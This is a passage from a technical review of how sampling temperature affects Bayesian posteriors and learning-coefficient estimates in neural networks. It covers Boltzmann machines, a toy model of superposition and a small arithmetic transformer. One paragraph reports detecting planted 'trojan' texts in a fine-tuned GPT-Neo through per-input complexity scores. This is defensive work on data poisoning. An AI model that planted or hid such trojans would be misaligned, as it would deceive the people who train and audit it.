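All three quantities changed smoothly, so the evidence for transitions comes from the peaks in susceptibility. Such peaks can also occur without a transition. In a quadratic bowl, which has only one solution, the susceptibility of u², the squared displacement along a direction of curvature μ, is proportional to τ/(τμ + γ)². This peaks at τ = γ/μ, the temperature at which the loss starts to constrain u more strongly than the pull does. A peak that grew and narrowed as the model or data set got larger would be stronger evidence of a transition.

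The paper proves that the average of any quantity changes with β at a rate equal to the covariance of that quantity with the total log-likelihood, so the rate cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. An abrupt change therefore requires very large fluctuations, which ordinary finite models with finite data do not have, and a perfectly sharp transition needs some limit of infinite size. Deep networks are large and have many redundant units, but a strong pull towards a trained network would prevent those units from collapsing. The ten-unit experiment sampled under an ordinary prior instead.

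### Data directions in a spherical Boltzmann machine

A Boltzmann machine is a generative model that assigns an energy to every data vector and produces low-energy vectors more often. In the spherical version, a data vector x has N components and squared length N, and its probability is proportional to exp(½xᵀWx), where the symmetric matrix W contains the model's parameters. Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026) solved this model for large N in *Spherical Boltzmann machines*. Their posterior includes weight decay, a pull of strength g towards W = 0, and they divide the posterior's whole exponent, including the prior, by a temperature T.

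The training vectors define a set of data directions with sizes c₁ > c₂ > …, which are the eigenvalues of the sum of the products xxᵀ, divided by N. When weight decay is strong, with g above c₁, and T is below g, a draw of W is approximately the sum of two parts. One part is fixed by the data and has the eigenvalue c_k/g along direction k. The other is random noise, whose eigenvalues fill the interval from −2√(T/g) to 2√(T/g). Random-matrix theory shows that the data direction stands out only if c_k/g exceeds √(T/g), which means

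T < c_k²/g.

Below this temperature, one eigenvalue of W separates from the noise, and its eigenvector partly aligns with the data direction. The squared cosine of the angle between the eigenvector and the data direction is 1 − Tg/c_k² below the threshold and zero above it. For three training vectors with c = 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and g = 2, the thresholds are 1.125, 0.5 and 0.125, and the squared cosines are as follows.

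| T | Direction with c = 1.5 | Direction with c = 1 | Direction with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The part of W that comes from the data does not depend on T. All three directions are present in the average of W at every temperature, and averaging enough draws would reveal them even at T = 1.5. Cooling reduces the noise until they are visible in a single draw, with the largest pattern appearing first and the smallest last.

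The thresholds are sharp because N is large. In a small matrix, the largest eigenvalue of the noise varies from draw to draw, and the edge of the noise interval becomes exact only as N grows. The weight matrices of deep networks are large enough for sharp thresholds, but the calculation also assumes that only a few data directions are strong.

A direction can detach in the weights without affecting what the machine generates. In the regime of the table, generated vectors still point almost equally in all directions. A data direction appears in the output only if it condenses, meaning that generated vectors acquire large components along it. In *Replica Theory of Spherical Boltzmann Machine Ensembles*, Tulinski, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues (2026) found that directions condense one after another as the weight decay is lowered. With three bump-shaped training vectors, N = 1,000 and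 the temperature fixed at 1.075, the number of condensed directions rose from zero to three, and Monte Carlo simulations agreed closely with the theory. Weight decay holds the parameters near zero much as the localizing pull holds them near a trained network, so the setting that reveals structure here resembles the radius r more than the temperature.

In the same model, cooling reveals nothing over wide ranges of temperature. When K data points lie close to a space of D dimensions, the theory gives a freezing temperature of roughly K/D. Well below it, the condensed components stay the same as T changes. One simulation used 800 bumps close to a plane, so its freezing temperature was about 400, and at T = 2 it was already effectively at zero temperature.

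### The best temperature for prediction

Temperature also affects how well an ensemble of spherical Boltzmann machines predicts new data. Tulinski, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues define the best temperature, T*, as the one at which the ensemble's average predictions give the lowest cross-entropy (average negative log-probability) on test points. They found that T* rises as the test data become less similar to the training data. For K training points along a single line and a test point somewhat off it, T* is close to the freezing temperature, which is about K. Below this temperature, the machines assign a higher likelihood to their training data than to the data they generate, which is a sign of overfitting. A warmer ensemble reduces this overfitting.

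The calculation in *Spherical Boltzmann machines* uses a different measure of error and two training vectors from a known "teacher" machine. Even in this simple model, the best temperature varies. It is below T = 1 with a strong signal or strong weight decay, and above T = 1 with a weak signal or weak weight decay. In part of the range, the single most probable W does best, which corresponds to T = 0. Tulinski and colleagues explain that concentrating the posterior helps when it is already informative, and that averaging over it helps otherwise.

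To test the idea on a deep network, Tulinski and colleagues trained ensembles of ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 300,000 parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They sampled the parameters with SGLD at several temperatures and evaluated the predictions on the 1,000 test images least similar to the training set. The ensembles performed best at a temperature between 0, which gives the single most probable network, and 1, which gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

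The experiment supports the claim that an intermediate temperature can predict best on unusual images. It provides no evidence of a cascade in a deep network, because it measured prediction error rather than which patterns each ensemble had learned. The value of T* in the simplest version of the theory does not carry over to the classifier either. Points along a line give a T* of about K, whereas the classifier's T* was below 1 with 50,000 training images.

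Other generative models reproduce some of the effects more directly. Tulinski and colleagues trained Potts models, which are Boltzmann machines for sequences of discrete symbols, on protein sequences. With enough regularization, the learned weights contained data directions that hardly appeared in the generated sequences, and generating at a lower temperature made them visible. That temperature, like a chatbot's, acts only on the outputs. The results also match the theory only qualitatively. The theory's condensation depends on fixing the length of x and would not occur in an ordinary Gaussian model.

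### A threshold that comes from the approximation

A sharp transition can also arise from the method used to approximate a posterior. In *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026) studied a linear network with d inputs, one hidden layer of M neurons and a single output. Its prediction is the sum over neurons of b(a·x), where a is a neuron's vector of input weights and b is its output weight. They approximated the tempered posterior by variational inference, which chooses the closest distribution from a simple family. In their family, the weights are Gaussian, the neurons are independent of each other, and each neuron's input weights are independent of its output weight.

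At the ordinary temperature, τ = n, the data have no effect on a wide network of this kind. The best approximation sets the average of every weight to zero, so the average prediction is zero for every input. Zhang and Randrianarisoa asked how much colder the posterior must be for the data to have an effect.

The answer comes from comparing a cost and a benefit. Suppose that the average prediction is w·x. The prior penalizes a and b quadratically, but the prediction depends on their product, and the cheapest way to produce w costs √(dM)|w|. This cost is proportional to |w|, not to its square, and it is lowest when a single neuron carries the whole average. The benefit, the reduction in the loss term, is at most τ|R||w|/σ², where R is the vector of least-squares weights (for inputs scaled to have equal variance and no correlation) and σ² is the noise variance. Both grow in proportion to |w|,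 so the best w is exactly zero until

τ > σ²√(dM)/|R|.

Call the right-hand side τ₀. In a very wide network, the average prediction above the threshold is 1 − τ₀/τ times the least-squares prediction.

With σ² = 20, d = 2 and |R| = 2, the threshold is about 1,400 for 10,000 neurons and about 14,000 for a million. The exact posterior of an infinitely wide network has no such threshold. Its average prediction is τ/(τ + dσ²) times the least-squares prediction, which rises smoothly, like one term of the soft count. With 40 data points, the exact posterior gives half the least-squares prediction at τ = 40, where the approximation gives zero. At τ = 1,400, where the approximation for 10,000 neurons first becomes nonzero, the exact posterior gives 97% of the least-squares prediction.

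The variance of the approximation's predictions changes at a different temperature from their mean. It stays near the prior value until τ is of order nM, well after the mean has reached the least-squares prediction. No schedule that lowers the temperature as a power of the width recovers both the mean and the variance of the exact untempered posterior. Zhang and Randrianarisoa checked the limits numerically for networks of up to 2²⁸ neurons. At the largest width, every curve was within 0.01 of its predicted limit, except for two variances that converge slowly.

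Here a smooth dependence on temperature turned into two transitions, neither of which revealed a feature of the data. SGLD does not make the variational approximation's independence assumption, so this threshold should not occur in it. But variational methods are common for large networks, and a sudden change in a variational approximation needs checking against a sampler that does not share its assumptions. The proof covers linear networks with one hidden layer, and Zhang and Randrianarisoa leave deeper and nonlinear networks open.

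### Solid and liquid layers

Different parts of one network can respond differently at the same temperature. In *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine*, Huang, Chan and colleagues (2025) simulated a ten-layer network that learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The training images and their labels stay fixed while the weights vary. The hidden neurons can also vary for each image, whereas in an ordinary network the input and weights determine their values. The energy measures how far each neuron is from the value that the previous layer would give it. At zero temperature, the model becomes an ordinary network.

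Huang and colleagues ran the simulation at a temperature of 10⁻⁵. Partway through, they made copies of the network that started with the same weights and neuron values but different random velocities. They then measured the overlap, or how similar the copies' neurons remained, in each layer. They called a layer solid if its overlap at the end of the run was above 1/e, or about 0.37, and liquid if it was below.

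The layers near the input and output were solid, and the middle layers were liquid. Independently trained networks had almost unrelated weights in a typical middle layer. In a layer near the output, the weight settings formed clusters within clusters. Test accuracy still reached about 98%, so the network can classify well even though the data leave the weights in its middle layers largely unconstrained.

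The depth of the solid regions grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training images per neuron in a layer, as an earlier theory had predicted for very wide networks and random data. In the case tested, making the network deeper than ten layers only added liquid layers. The overlap changes gradually from layer to layer, and the 1/e cutoff between solid and liquid is a convention. The solid layers were also still changing after the central ones had settled, so part of the difference is in how fast each layer moves, and more layers might count as liquid in a longer run.

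The layer-by-layer result comes from a single temperature, so it does not show that layers melt one after another on heating. Huang and colleagues repeated the simulation at other temperatures, but compared only the energy and the accuracy. The final accuracy hardly changed except at the highest temperature, 10⁻².

It is also unclear how far the pattern extends to ordinary deep networks. The simulated layers had only 5 to 40 neurons, and their middle neurons could deviate from what the input dictated, so the middle of the network had more freedom than usual. Measuring the overlap of the weights alone in a standard network at several temperatures would test whether its middle layers melt first.

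## The order of solutions in a toy model of superposition

It is easier to check whether cooling replaces one learned solution with another in a network whose solutions are known in advance. The toy model of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, comes close to being such a network. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. As *Math for AI safety* explains, the overlap is tolerable as long as only a few features are active at once.

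### Polygons as solutions

The model is a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input x lists the strengths of six features. The network reduces them to two numbers, Wx, and outputs

ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W has one column per feature, which one can draw as an arrow in the plane, and b has one bias per feature, so there are 18 parameters. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a version in which each input has exactly one active feature, with a strength between 0 and 1. The loss is the average squared error of the reconstruction.

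They proved that certain regular polygons, which they call k-gons, are critical points of this loss, where its gradient is zero. In the 5-gon, five arrows of length 1.17 point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and their biases are −0.28. If the first feature has strength 1 and the others are zero, its own output is 1.37 − 0.28 = 1.09, and the output for each neighbouring feature is 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14. At strength 0.5, the bias reduces the neighbours' outputs to zero. The sixth feature has no arrow, and the network always reconstructs it as zero.

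A variant called the 5⁺-gon gives the missing feature a positive bias of 1/12, which is the feature's average strength, so the network always outputs that average for it. The 4-gon has similar variants. In some of them, one or more of the four arrows are "dead", meaning that the bias is so negative that the output is always zero.

| Solution | What it represents | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gon | four features | 0.111 | about 5.3 (estimated) |
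| 4⁺-gon | four features and one constant guess | 0.104 | about 5.8 (estimated) |
| 5-gon | five features | 0.0687 | 7 |
| 5⁺-gon | five features and one constant guess | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| 6-gon | six features | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The exact coefficients come from counting the directions in which the parameters can change without affecting the loss. Rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged, and every other change to the 6-gon raises it, so its LLC is 17/2. In the 5-gon, the sixth arrow (two parameters) and its bias can also vary without affecting the loss, which lowers the LLC by 3/2. The 5⁺-gon fixes those three parameters again. The 4-gons have no exact value because the loss is not smooth there.

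### When one phase overtakes another

Each polygon, together with the parameter settings near it, forms a phase that competes with the others for posterior mass. Compare a simple phase with a more complex one whose loss is lower by ΔL and whose LLC is higher by Δλ. By the free-energy formula, F ≈ τL + λ log τ, the complex phase gains τΔL from its better fit and loses Δλ log τ from its complexity, so the two phases hold equal mass when

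τΔL = Δλ log τ.

With a loss gap of 0.05 and a complexity gap of 15, this requires τ/log τ = 300, so the phases cross near τ = 2,300. Most of the mass is in the simple phase below that value and in the complex phase above it. The equation has another root just above τ = 1, which can be ignored because the formula holds only for large τ.

This kind of change is much sharper than a direction crossing the threshold in a quadratic bowl. In the example, the complex phase's share of the mass goes from 10% to 90% as τ rises by 4%, from about 2,275 to 2,376. A direction in the soft count needs an 81-fold increase in τ to make the same change.

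Some phases never dominate. For example, the 5⁺-gon has the same LLC as the 6-gon but a higher loss, so it has less mass than the 6-gon at every τ. More generally, a phase between two others dominates at some τ only if the ratio Δλ/ΔL is smaller for the step into it than for the step out of it. The ratio is about 40 from the 4-gon to the 5-gon and 73 from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, so the formula predicts the order 4, 5, 6 as τ rises.

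The formula depends on the number of data points n and the inverse temperature β only through their product, τ = nβ, so doubling n moves the crossing exactly as doubling β does. In practice the equivalence is only approximate, because new data also change the measured loss. With few data points, the loss gap between two phases may differ by chance from its long-run average. Adding data averages out this error, while raising β without adding data makes the posterior depend on it more strongly.

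### Sampling at growing sample size

Chen and colleagues tested the predicted order by varying n with β fixed at 1, so τ = n. They used the No-U-Turn sampler, a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The prior was a standard Gaussian centred on zero, so nothing kept the draws near a trained network. For each n, they generated 10 data sets, ran six chains on each from random starting points, and kept 3,000 draws per data set. They classified each draw by the number of corners in the outline around its arrows and the number of positive biases.

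The 5-gon held most of the mass below n = 600 and the 6-gon above n = 700. The formula predicts a crossing at n = 601 when it includes a constant for the prior, which gives less weight to the 6-gon because its arrows are longer. Without the constant, the predicted crossing would be near n = 445. The comparison is unreliable below n = 400 because many draws there lay far from any known polygon.

With five features instead of six, the 5-gon replaced the 4-gon. As predicted, the 4⁺-gon never dominated, although its loss is lower than the 4-gon's. With four features, the 4-gon, which reconstructs every input perfectly, dominated at every n.

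The match in order is stronger evidence than the match in sample size. Chen and colleagues state a likelihood proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), but the losses in the formula are squared errors without the ½. If the sampler used the likelihood as stated, the loss gap would be half as large and the predicted crossing would be near n = 1,300. Either the code left out the ½, or constants missing from the formula compensated for it. Chen and colleagues include only the prior's constant and acknowledge that the other constants are poorly understood.

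This is the clearest case so far in which a neural network's posterior moves to a different solution as τ rises, and the new solution represents a feature that the old one did not. However, the sixth feature belongs to the new network and is not hidden in the 5-gon. A sampler held tightly around a trained 5-gon would keep returning 5-gons at any temperature.

The sampler also failed at large values of τ. At n = 4,000, most chains started in the 5⁺-gon phase and rarely left it, and only one of them reached the 6-gon. The share of 6-gons among the draws therefore mostly reflected how many chains had started in the 6-gon. This meant the sampler could not test the formula at large n, where the formula is most trustworthy.

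### The order during gradient training

For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the same six-feature model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary method of taking small downhill steps on random batches. They used 1,000 training examples, batches of 20 and 4,500 passes through the data. They started training from a slightly perturbed 4-gon so that it would pass through high-loss solutions early. Fewer than ten of the 30 runs made a transition. In another experiment, they started 400 runs from posterior draws at n = 100.

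The loss dropped suddenly between plateaus that matched the known polygons. Each time the loss dropped, the estimated LLC jumped, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases". The transitions went from 4-gons with dead arrows to 4-gons with fewer, and from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon and then the 5⁺-gon.

Both experiments therefore moved towards lower loss and higher complexity, but they ended at different solutions. Training never went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the clearest transition in the posterior. With 1,000 examples, the 6-gon holds most of the posterior mass, but the training runs stayed among the 4-gons and 5-gons. Some runs moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, which never dominates the posterior. By the crossing formula, the 5⁺-gon overtakes the 5-gon only near n = 1,600. At n = 1,000, the 5-gon still has about 30 times as much mass as the 5⁺-gon, so these runs moved to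 the phase with less mass.

Neubauer and Assis reproduced the results in *toy models of superposition 2* and extended them to data in which several features can be active at once. They did 4,000 runs, using 200 random seeds for each combination of ten sparsity levels and two kinds of starting point. Solutions with lower loss tended to have higher LLC estimates. Runs that started near a 4-gon seldom reached a hexagon, even where hexagons had the lowest loss, and often kept dead arrows to the end. Hexagons appeared more often in a few trials with a larger step size, so the solution that training reaches depends partly on the optimizer.

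Neubauer and Assis also point out that their best solution for sparse data is a hexagon that Chen and colleagues did not classify, with arrows of length √2 and biases of −1. This does not contradict the predicted order, because the two groups used different data. Neubauer and Assis's features are either 0 or 1, and the hexagon reconstructs a single active feature perfectly. For the features of varying strength that Chen and colleagues used, its loss would be about 0.083, higher than the 5-gon's.

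### Do training transitions have counterparts in the posterior?

Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that whenever training moves from one phase to another, the posterior makes the same transition at some sample size. The converse is false, because the posterior's transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon did not occur in training. The two phases may be far apart or separated by a high barrier. This affects an optimizer, which has to follow a path between them, but not the posterior, which depends only on how their probability masses compare.

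The hypothesis requires only that the two phases swap places in the ranking by mass. A third phase may dominate both, and the swap may happen at a sample size far from the one used in training. If constants are ignored, the crossing formula gives such a swap for practically any transition in which the loss falls and the LLC rises, so the opposing staircases are most of the evidence. Chen and colleagues checked each observed transition with the prior's constant included and found a predicted crossing for all but two. Those two were between 4-gons with dead arrows and would occur at sample sizes too small for the formula to be reliable.

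A training transition that lowered both the loss and the LLC would count against the hypothesis. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) reports a similar case in a toy model with six inputs and two hidden dimensions, trained with the Adam optimizer on features of unequal importance. The LLC estimate fell by a factor of 3.3 across the main transition, around step 250. But the earlier measurement was at step 0, before any training, and the estimator assumes that the network is near a minimum, so this comparison is weak evidence about a transition between two phases.

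*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* reports the usual pattern outside the toy model, in networks that learned by trial and error to earn rewards. Rapid drops in regret, the reward lost relative to the best possible behaviour, coincided with rapid rises in the LLC estimate.

None of this explains why SGD should follow the posterior's order. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that Langevin dynamics pull the parameters towards the more singular parts of a set of equally good solutions, but notes that there is little reason in advance to expect the same of SGD. Gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts, so the loss should fall whether or not SGD follows the posterior's order. The rise in complexity with each drop in loss is more informative, but one would expect that of any learner that picks up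 features one at a time.

### Chains that slip into a better solution

The LLC estimates in these experiments come from SGLD, which often failed at high-loss polygons. A chain started at a high-loss 4-gon could move to a phase with lower loss. The average loss over its draws then fell below the loss at the starting point, which made the estimate negative. This happened at some points along the training runs, because Chen and colleagues used one step size throughout and could not know in advance which polygons a run would visit.

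They attribute the slips to steps that were too large, but the pull was also weak. At γ = 1 the matching radius r is 1, about the length of an arrow, so the pull did little to keep a chain in its original phase. Leaving a poor phase would be correct for a sampler meant to cover the whole posterior. It is a failure here only because the LLC describes one phase, so the draws used to estimate it have to stay in that phase.

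For their table of estimates, Chen and colleagues used γ = 0.1, 5,000 data points and 10,000 steps. They ran ten chains from each polygon and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the draws had a lower loss than the polygon itself. They chose the step size by hand for each group of polygons so that most chains passed. The remaining chains gave estimates of 7.7 for the 5-gon, 9.9 for the 5⁺-gon and 9.0 for the 6-gon, with standard deviations between about 0.6 and 1.3. The exact values are 7, 8.5 and 8.5. The estimates were good enough to separate the 5-gon from the 6-gon, but the estimate for the 5⁺-gon was higher than for the 6-gon, even though their exact values are equal.

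The hand-chosen step sizes could also have produced part of the rise in the LLC estimates. The steps ranged from 0.0000005 for the polygons with the highest loss to 0.00005 for those with the lowest, and the estimates rose in almost the same order, from 0 to more than 9. With the smallest step, the noise moves a parameter by only about 0.07 over the whole run, and a chain that has not reached equilibrium gives an estimate that is too low. The order itself is probably real, because exact calculations for the four-feature model give an LLC of 0 when all four arrows are dead, 1 to 2.5 when three are, and 4 to 5.5 when none are. The value within each range depends on the direction of approach.

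### How long a transition takes

The crossing formula compares masses and has no time variable. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy also predicts how long training takes to change phase. The idea comes from Arrhenius's law in chemistry, where the time a reaction takes grows exponentially with the energy barrier divided by the temperature. Lakkapragada replaced the barrier with the difference in free energy between the start and end of a transition, and predicted that the logarithm of the time would be linear in this difference.

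One test used grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of all pairs, and 168 of them grokked. The fitted line sloped downwards, which Lakkapragada counts as agreement, but the points scattered widely around it. The downward slope is also weak support because the paper subtracts the final free energy from the initial one, and with that definition and a positive temperature, its formula gives an upward slope.

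The other test used 60 toy models of superposition. A transition was defined as a stretch in which the smoothed loss fell by at least 10% of its total decrease. This time the line sloped upwards, but it sloped downwards with a cruder method of detecting transitions. Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive.

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, give a reason to doubt that the difference in free energy is the right quantity. They considered Langevin dynamics in d dimensions, with two separate sets of equally good solutions, and proved a formula for the average time to get from one set to the other at low temperature. Up to a power of log τ, it is

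time ≈ C τ^(d/2 − λ) e^(τh),

where h is the height of the lowest pass between the sets, λ is the LLC of the set where the process starts, and C depends on the shapes of the starting set and the pass. The LLC of the destination does not appear. What matters most is the barrier, which Lakkapragada did not measure and names as a goal for future work.

The starting set's LLC can still matter at moderate temperatures. Suppose two starting sets have LLCs of 7 and 8.5 and are otherwise alike. At τ = 1,000, the process stays about 32,000 times longer in the set with the lower LLC. Raising the barrier by 0.01 has a similar effect, a factor of about 22,000. At τ = 4,000, the factor is about 250,000 for the LLC and 2 × 10¹⁷ for the barrier, so the barrier matters far more. The theorem does not strictly cover the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon, whose losses differ, but the same exponential growth would explain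 why chains at n = 4,000 stayed where they started.

Wang and Zhu caution that their formula assumes noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point, whereas the noise in SGD depends on the current parameters. Training may also leave a plateau without crossing a barrier. In deep linear networks, for example, gradient descent passes near a series of saddle points, each with a downhill direction, and the time it spends near each one depends on how steep that direction is.

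## A transformer that adds and multiplies

Nobody has a list of the structures in an ordinary trained network like the list of polygons one can make for the toy model before sampling starts. Dmitry Vaintrob proposed in 2025 that temperature can sort a network's contents without such a list, because heating should destroy the least efficient circuits first. *Interpreting Complexity* (2025) tried this on a small transformer that had learned two kinds of arithmetic. The transformer's inputs fell into different groups at different temperatures.

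### Circuit efficiency

*The generalization phase diagram* (Vaintrob, 2025) explains the idea with French verbs. A program that conjugates them needs one rule for each regular class and a separate entry for each irregular verb. If memory runs short, the programmer keeps the rules and drops the entries, because a rule handles many verbs in a few lines of code. Vaintrob defines a circuit's efficiency as its importance (how much it reduces the error) divided by its complexity. A network under pressure to be simpler should likewise keep the circuits whose efficiency is above some cutoff and lose the rest.

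The crossing formula for phases implies that a circuit survives only if the loss it saves per unit of added complexity, ΔL/Δλ, exceeds (log τ)/τ. Heating lowers τ, which raises this cutoff from about 0.0009 at τ = 10,000 to about 0.046 at τ = 100.

A circuit that memorizes a single training example is about as inefficient as a circuit can be. With n examples, it improves the average loss by roughly 1/n while adding a fixed amount of complexity. Its efficiency is therefore 1/n, ignoring logarithms, and it should fail once τ drops below about n. Watanabe's setting, τ = n/log n, is slightly hotter than that. On this account, the standard LLC estimate describes a network that has just lost its memorized examples.

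*Efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, a later post in Vaintrob's series, works through modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by p. For p = 97 there are 9,409 pairs of numbers, so a memorized pair has an efficiency of about 1/9,409. A circuit that performs the addition has a complexity of order p but helps with every pair, so its efficiency is about 1/97. Heating should destroy the memorized pairs first because they are less efficient. Training also learns them first, because each one is simple, so a temperature sweep does not replay training in reverse. Vaintrob reports that experiments with Nina Panickssery showed this order and that the measured learning coefficients fitted the predicted efficiencies closely, but the post gives no figures.

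### The plateau prediction

In *The memorization generalization spectrum and learning*, Vaintrob defines a learning coefficient at every level of precision, whereas the LLC is defined only in the limit of zero error. The coefficient is the inverse of efficiency, so it measures how much complexity a circuit requires per unit of reduction in the logarithm of the error. Vaintrob predicts that in simple networks, this coefficient will be mostly flat when plotted against the logarithm of the temperature. It should jump where heating has removed one class of circuits and begins to remove the next, more efficient class. The length of each flat stretch would measure how much the corresponding class contributes to the network's performance.

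Suppose ten circuits each use 2 bits to halve the remaining loss, and ten others each use 7. As the temperature rises from the cold end, the estimate would stay near 7 for about the first thousandfold increase, then near 2 for another thousandfold. This agrees with interpreting λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve the error.

The example works because each circuit divides the loss by a fixed factor. The curve looks different if a circuit instead lowers the loss by a fixed amount, as with the earlier families A and B when w∗ is in A and the sampler moves freely. Below the crossing near τ = 1,460, most draws come from B, whose loss is 0.01 higher, so the estimate is 0.01τ plus B's coefficient. The estimate climbs to almost 15 above B's coefficient as τ approaches 1,460, then drops to A's coefficient, which is only 2 above B's, so the curve has a peak instead of a staircase. Vaintrob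 acknowledges that memorized examples combine by addition, and treats multiplication as a reasonable approximation for the first few.

Plateaus also require gaps between the classes, so a gapless spectrum produces none. Vaintrob invented a task with large gaps. The input is a string of ten letters from an alphabet of n letters. The correct answer is 1 if the string starts with a particular letter, one of n listed pairs, one of n² listed triples, and so on, and 0 otherwise. Each class of prefixes covers 1/n of all strings but has n times as many entries as the one before. With n = 100, the first entry removes one percentage point of error, and the next 100 entries and the 10,000 after them each remove one more point together, so the efficiency falls a hundredfold from class to class.

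Even for this task, Vaintrob expects smoothed steps, because a program can memorize half of a class. With D training examples, any circuit less efficient than 1/D also does worse than memorizing examples one by one, so all the finer classes merge. Vaintrob calls the picture a cartoon and warns that real networks do not divide neatly into circuits.

The hypothesis also predicts that interventions to test for a circuit researchers have located should fail in a network sampled above its critical temperature and succeed in one sampled below it.

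### Loss traces for single inputs

*Interpreting Complexity* splits the LLC estimate by input. If ℓ(x; w) is the loss on one input x, then

per-input LLC = τ × ( average of ℓ(x; w) over the draws − ℓ(x; w∗) ).

The average of these values over the data set is the ordinary estimate. The draws still come from the posterior for the whole data set, so a per-input LLC measures how much the loss on one input rises while the sampler limits the increase in total loss. The theory that relates λ to a volume does not apply to per-input LLCs.

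A loss trace keeps more detail by recording how far the loss on one input has moved from its starting value at each step of SGLD. A run of 1,000 steps therefore gives each input a list of 1,000 numbers. If two inputs depend on the same circuit, noise that damages the circuit should raise both losses at the same steps. Zach Furman explained in the comments on the post that the dot product of two traces estimates an average over the posterior. The order of the steps therefore carries no information once the chain has reached equilibrium, and only traces from the same chain are comparable.

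The post looks for groups using t-SNE, which places points on a plane so that close neighbours in the original data stay close. In the digit experiments, the post first scales every trace to the same length so that only its shape matters.

### Memorized digits

The first test used a two-layer classifier with 256 hidden units. Its training data was MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with random wrong labels on 10% of the images. No general rule predicts a random wrong label, so the network had to memorize those images. It reached near-perfect accuracy on both the mislabeled images and ordinary test images.

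The mislabelled images had clearly higher per-input LLCs. A linear regression on the traces distinguished the two kinds of image with over 95% accuracy. If mislabelled images made up 10% of the sample, calling every image normal would score 90%, but 96% of the images that the regression flagged were mislabelled. In a second network, trained on correct labels only, the highest per-input LLCs belonged to misshapen and ambiguous digits. The per-input LLCs did not correlate with the loss at the start of sampling, so they measure something other than how badly the network does on an image.

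At high temperatures, the loss traces of mislabelled and normal images looked alike. At lower temperatures, the losses on mislabelled images were raised almost uniformly, while most normal images stayed near their starting loss with occasional spikes. Vaintrob's hypothesis predicts this pattern, because a very hot sampler would damage everything and a cooler one would damage only the memorized examples.

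A smaller test used the language model GPT-Neo, further trained on simple children's stories and a few planted "trojan" texts, such as a sentence ending in random characters. The four listed trojans had per-input LLCs between 270 and 364, while the seven listed stories had values up to 217. However, the trojans' starting losses ranged from 4.9 to 10.1, compared with 4.3 to 6.4 for the stories. A model that has memorized a text should have a low loss on it, so it is unclear how well GPT-Neo had memorized the trojans. The post also acknowledges that simpler methods can detect such odd texts.

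### Clusters at different temperatures

The arithmetic experiment used a two-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 10 and multiplication modulo 29. There are 100 possible additions and 841 possible multiplications, so the sampling data included duplicates of the additions to give both tasks equal weight. Each number, including two-digit numbers, was a single token.

Double-digit multiplications had much higher per-input LLCs than single-digit multiplications or additions, and multiplications by zero had the lowest. In the first t-SNE plot, the additions formed a small cluster for each answer. Multiplications by zero formed two clusters, one for one-digit and one for two-digit numbers. Most other multiplications formed one large cluster.

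The post then repeated the sampling across a range of temperatures. The table summarizes its main description of the two ends.

| Inputs | High temperature | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Additions | one undivided group | a small cluster for each answer |
| Multiplications | a few large clusters, by number of digits, presence of a zero and range of the answer | many small clusters, some of them near additions |
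| Single-digit multiplications with answers below 10 | scattered among the additions | next to additions with the same answer |

If this description is right, the change is qualitative, because rescaling all the traces by the same factor could not split the additions by answer. *Interpreting Complexity* suggests that each temperature reveals a different level of abstraction, by analogy with renormalization in physics, where the description of a system depends on the scale of observation.

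A multiplication table coloured by per-input LLC shows a similar trend, with no strong pattern at high temperature and spirals of inputs with low LLCs at low temperature. The spiral shape comes from arithmetic, because cells with the same answer form such patterns in any multiplication table modulo 29. The sampling shows that the per-input LLC depends on the answer at low temperature.

### Which end is hot?

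The post is inconsistent about these clusters. According to the last sentence of its comparison, the additions form distinct clusters at high temperature while the multiplications form a "blob", and the reverse happens at low temperature. That sentence probably has its labels swapped, because everything else in that part of the text, including the sentence just before it, supports the table on the additions. The pattern for the multiplications is less certain. At low temperature they form one large cluster in the first plot but many small ones in the sweep, perhaps because the first plot comes from an intermediate temperature.

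A second contradiction is harder to resolve. To explain the clusters, the post proposes that a hot sampler can damage only inefficient circuits, while a cold one can also damage circuits that do something important. Vaintrob's hypothesis and the formula for the posterior both imply the opposite. A hot sampler can reach weights with higher loss, so it can damage everything a cold one can, and more. The post's own definition of temperature as 1/β and its description of hot sampling as broader exploration agree with Vaintrob.

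The digit experiments contain a similar reversal. In the main text, images cluster strongly by label at low temperatures, but in the appendix, raising the temperature breaks the clusters into more distinct groups by digit. Some plots may use inverse temperature and others temperature, but the wording does not make clear which plots use which.

The clusters therefore changed over the sweep, but it is still unclear whether the finer ones appeared on cooling or on heating. If the answer-by-answer clusters came from the hot end, where the noise is strongest, the obvious explanation would be noise in the weights that produce the output.

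### Clusters without circuits

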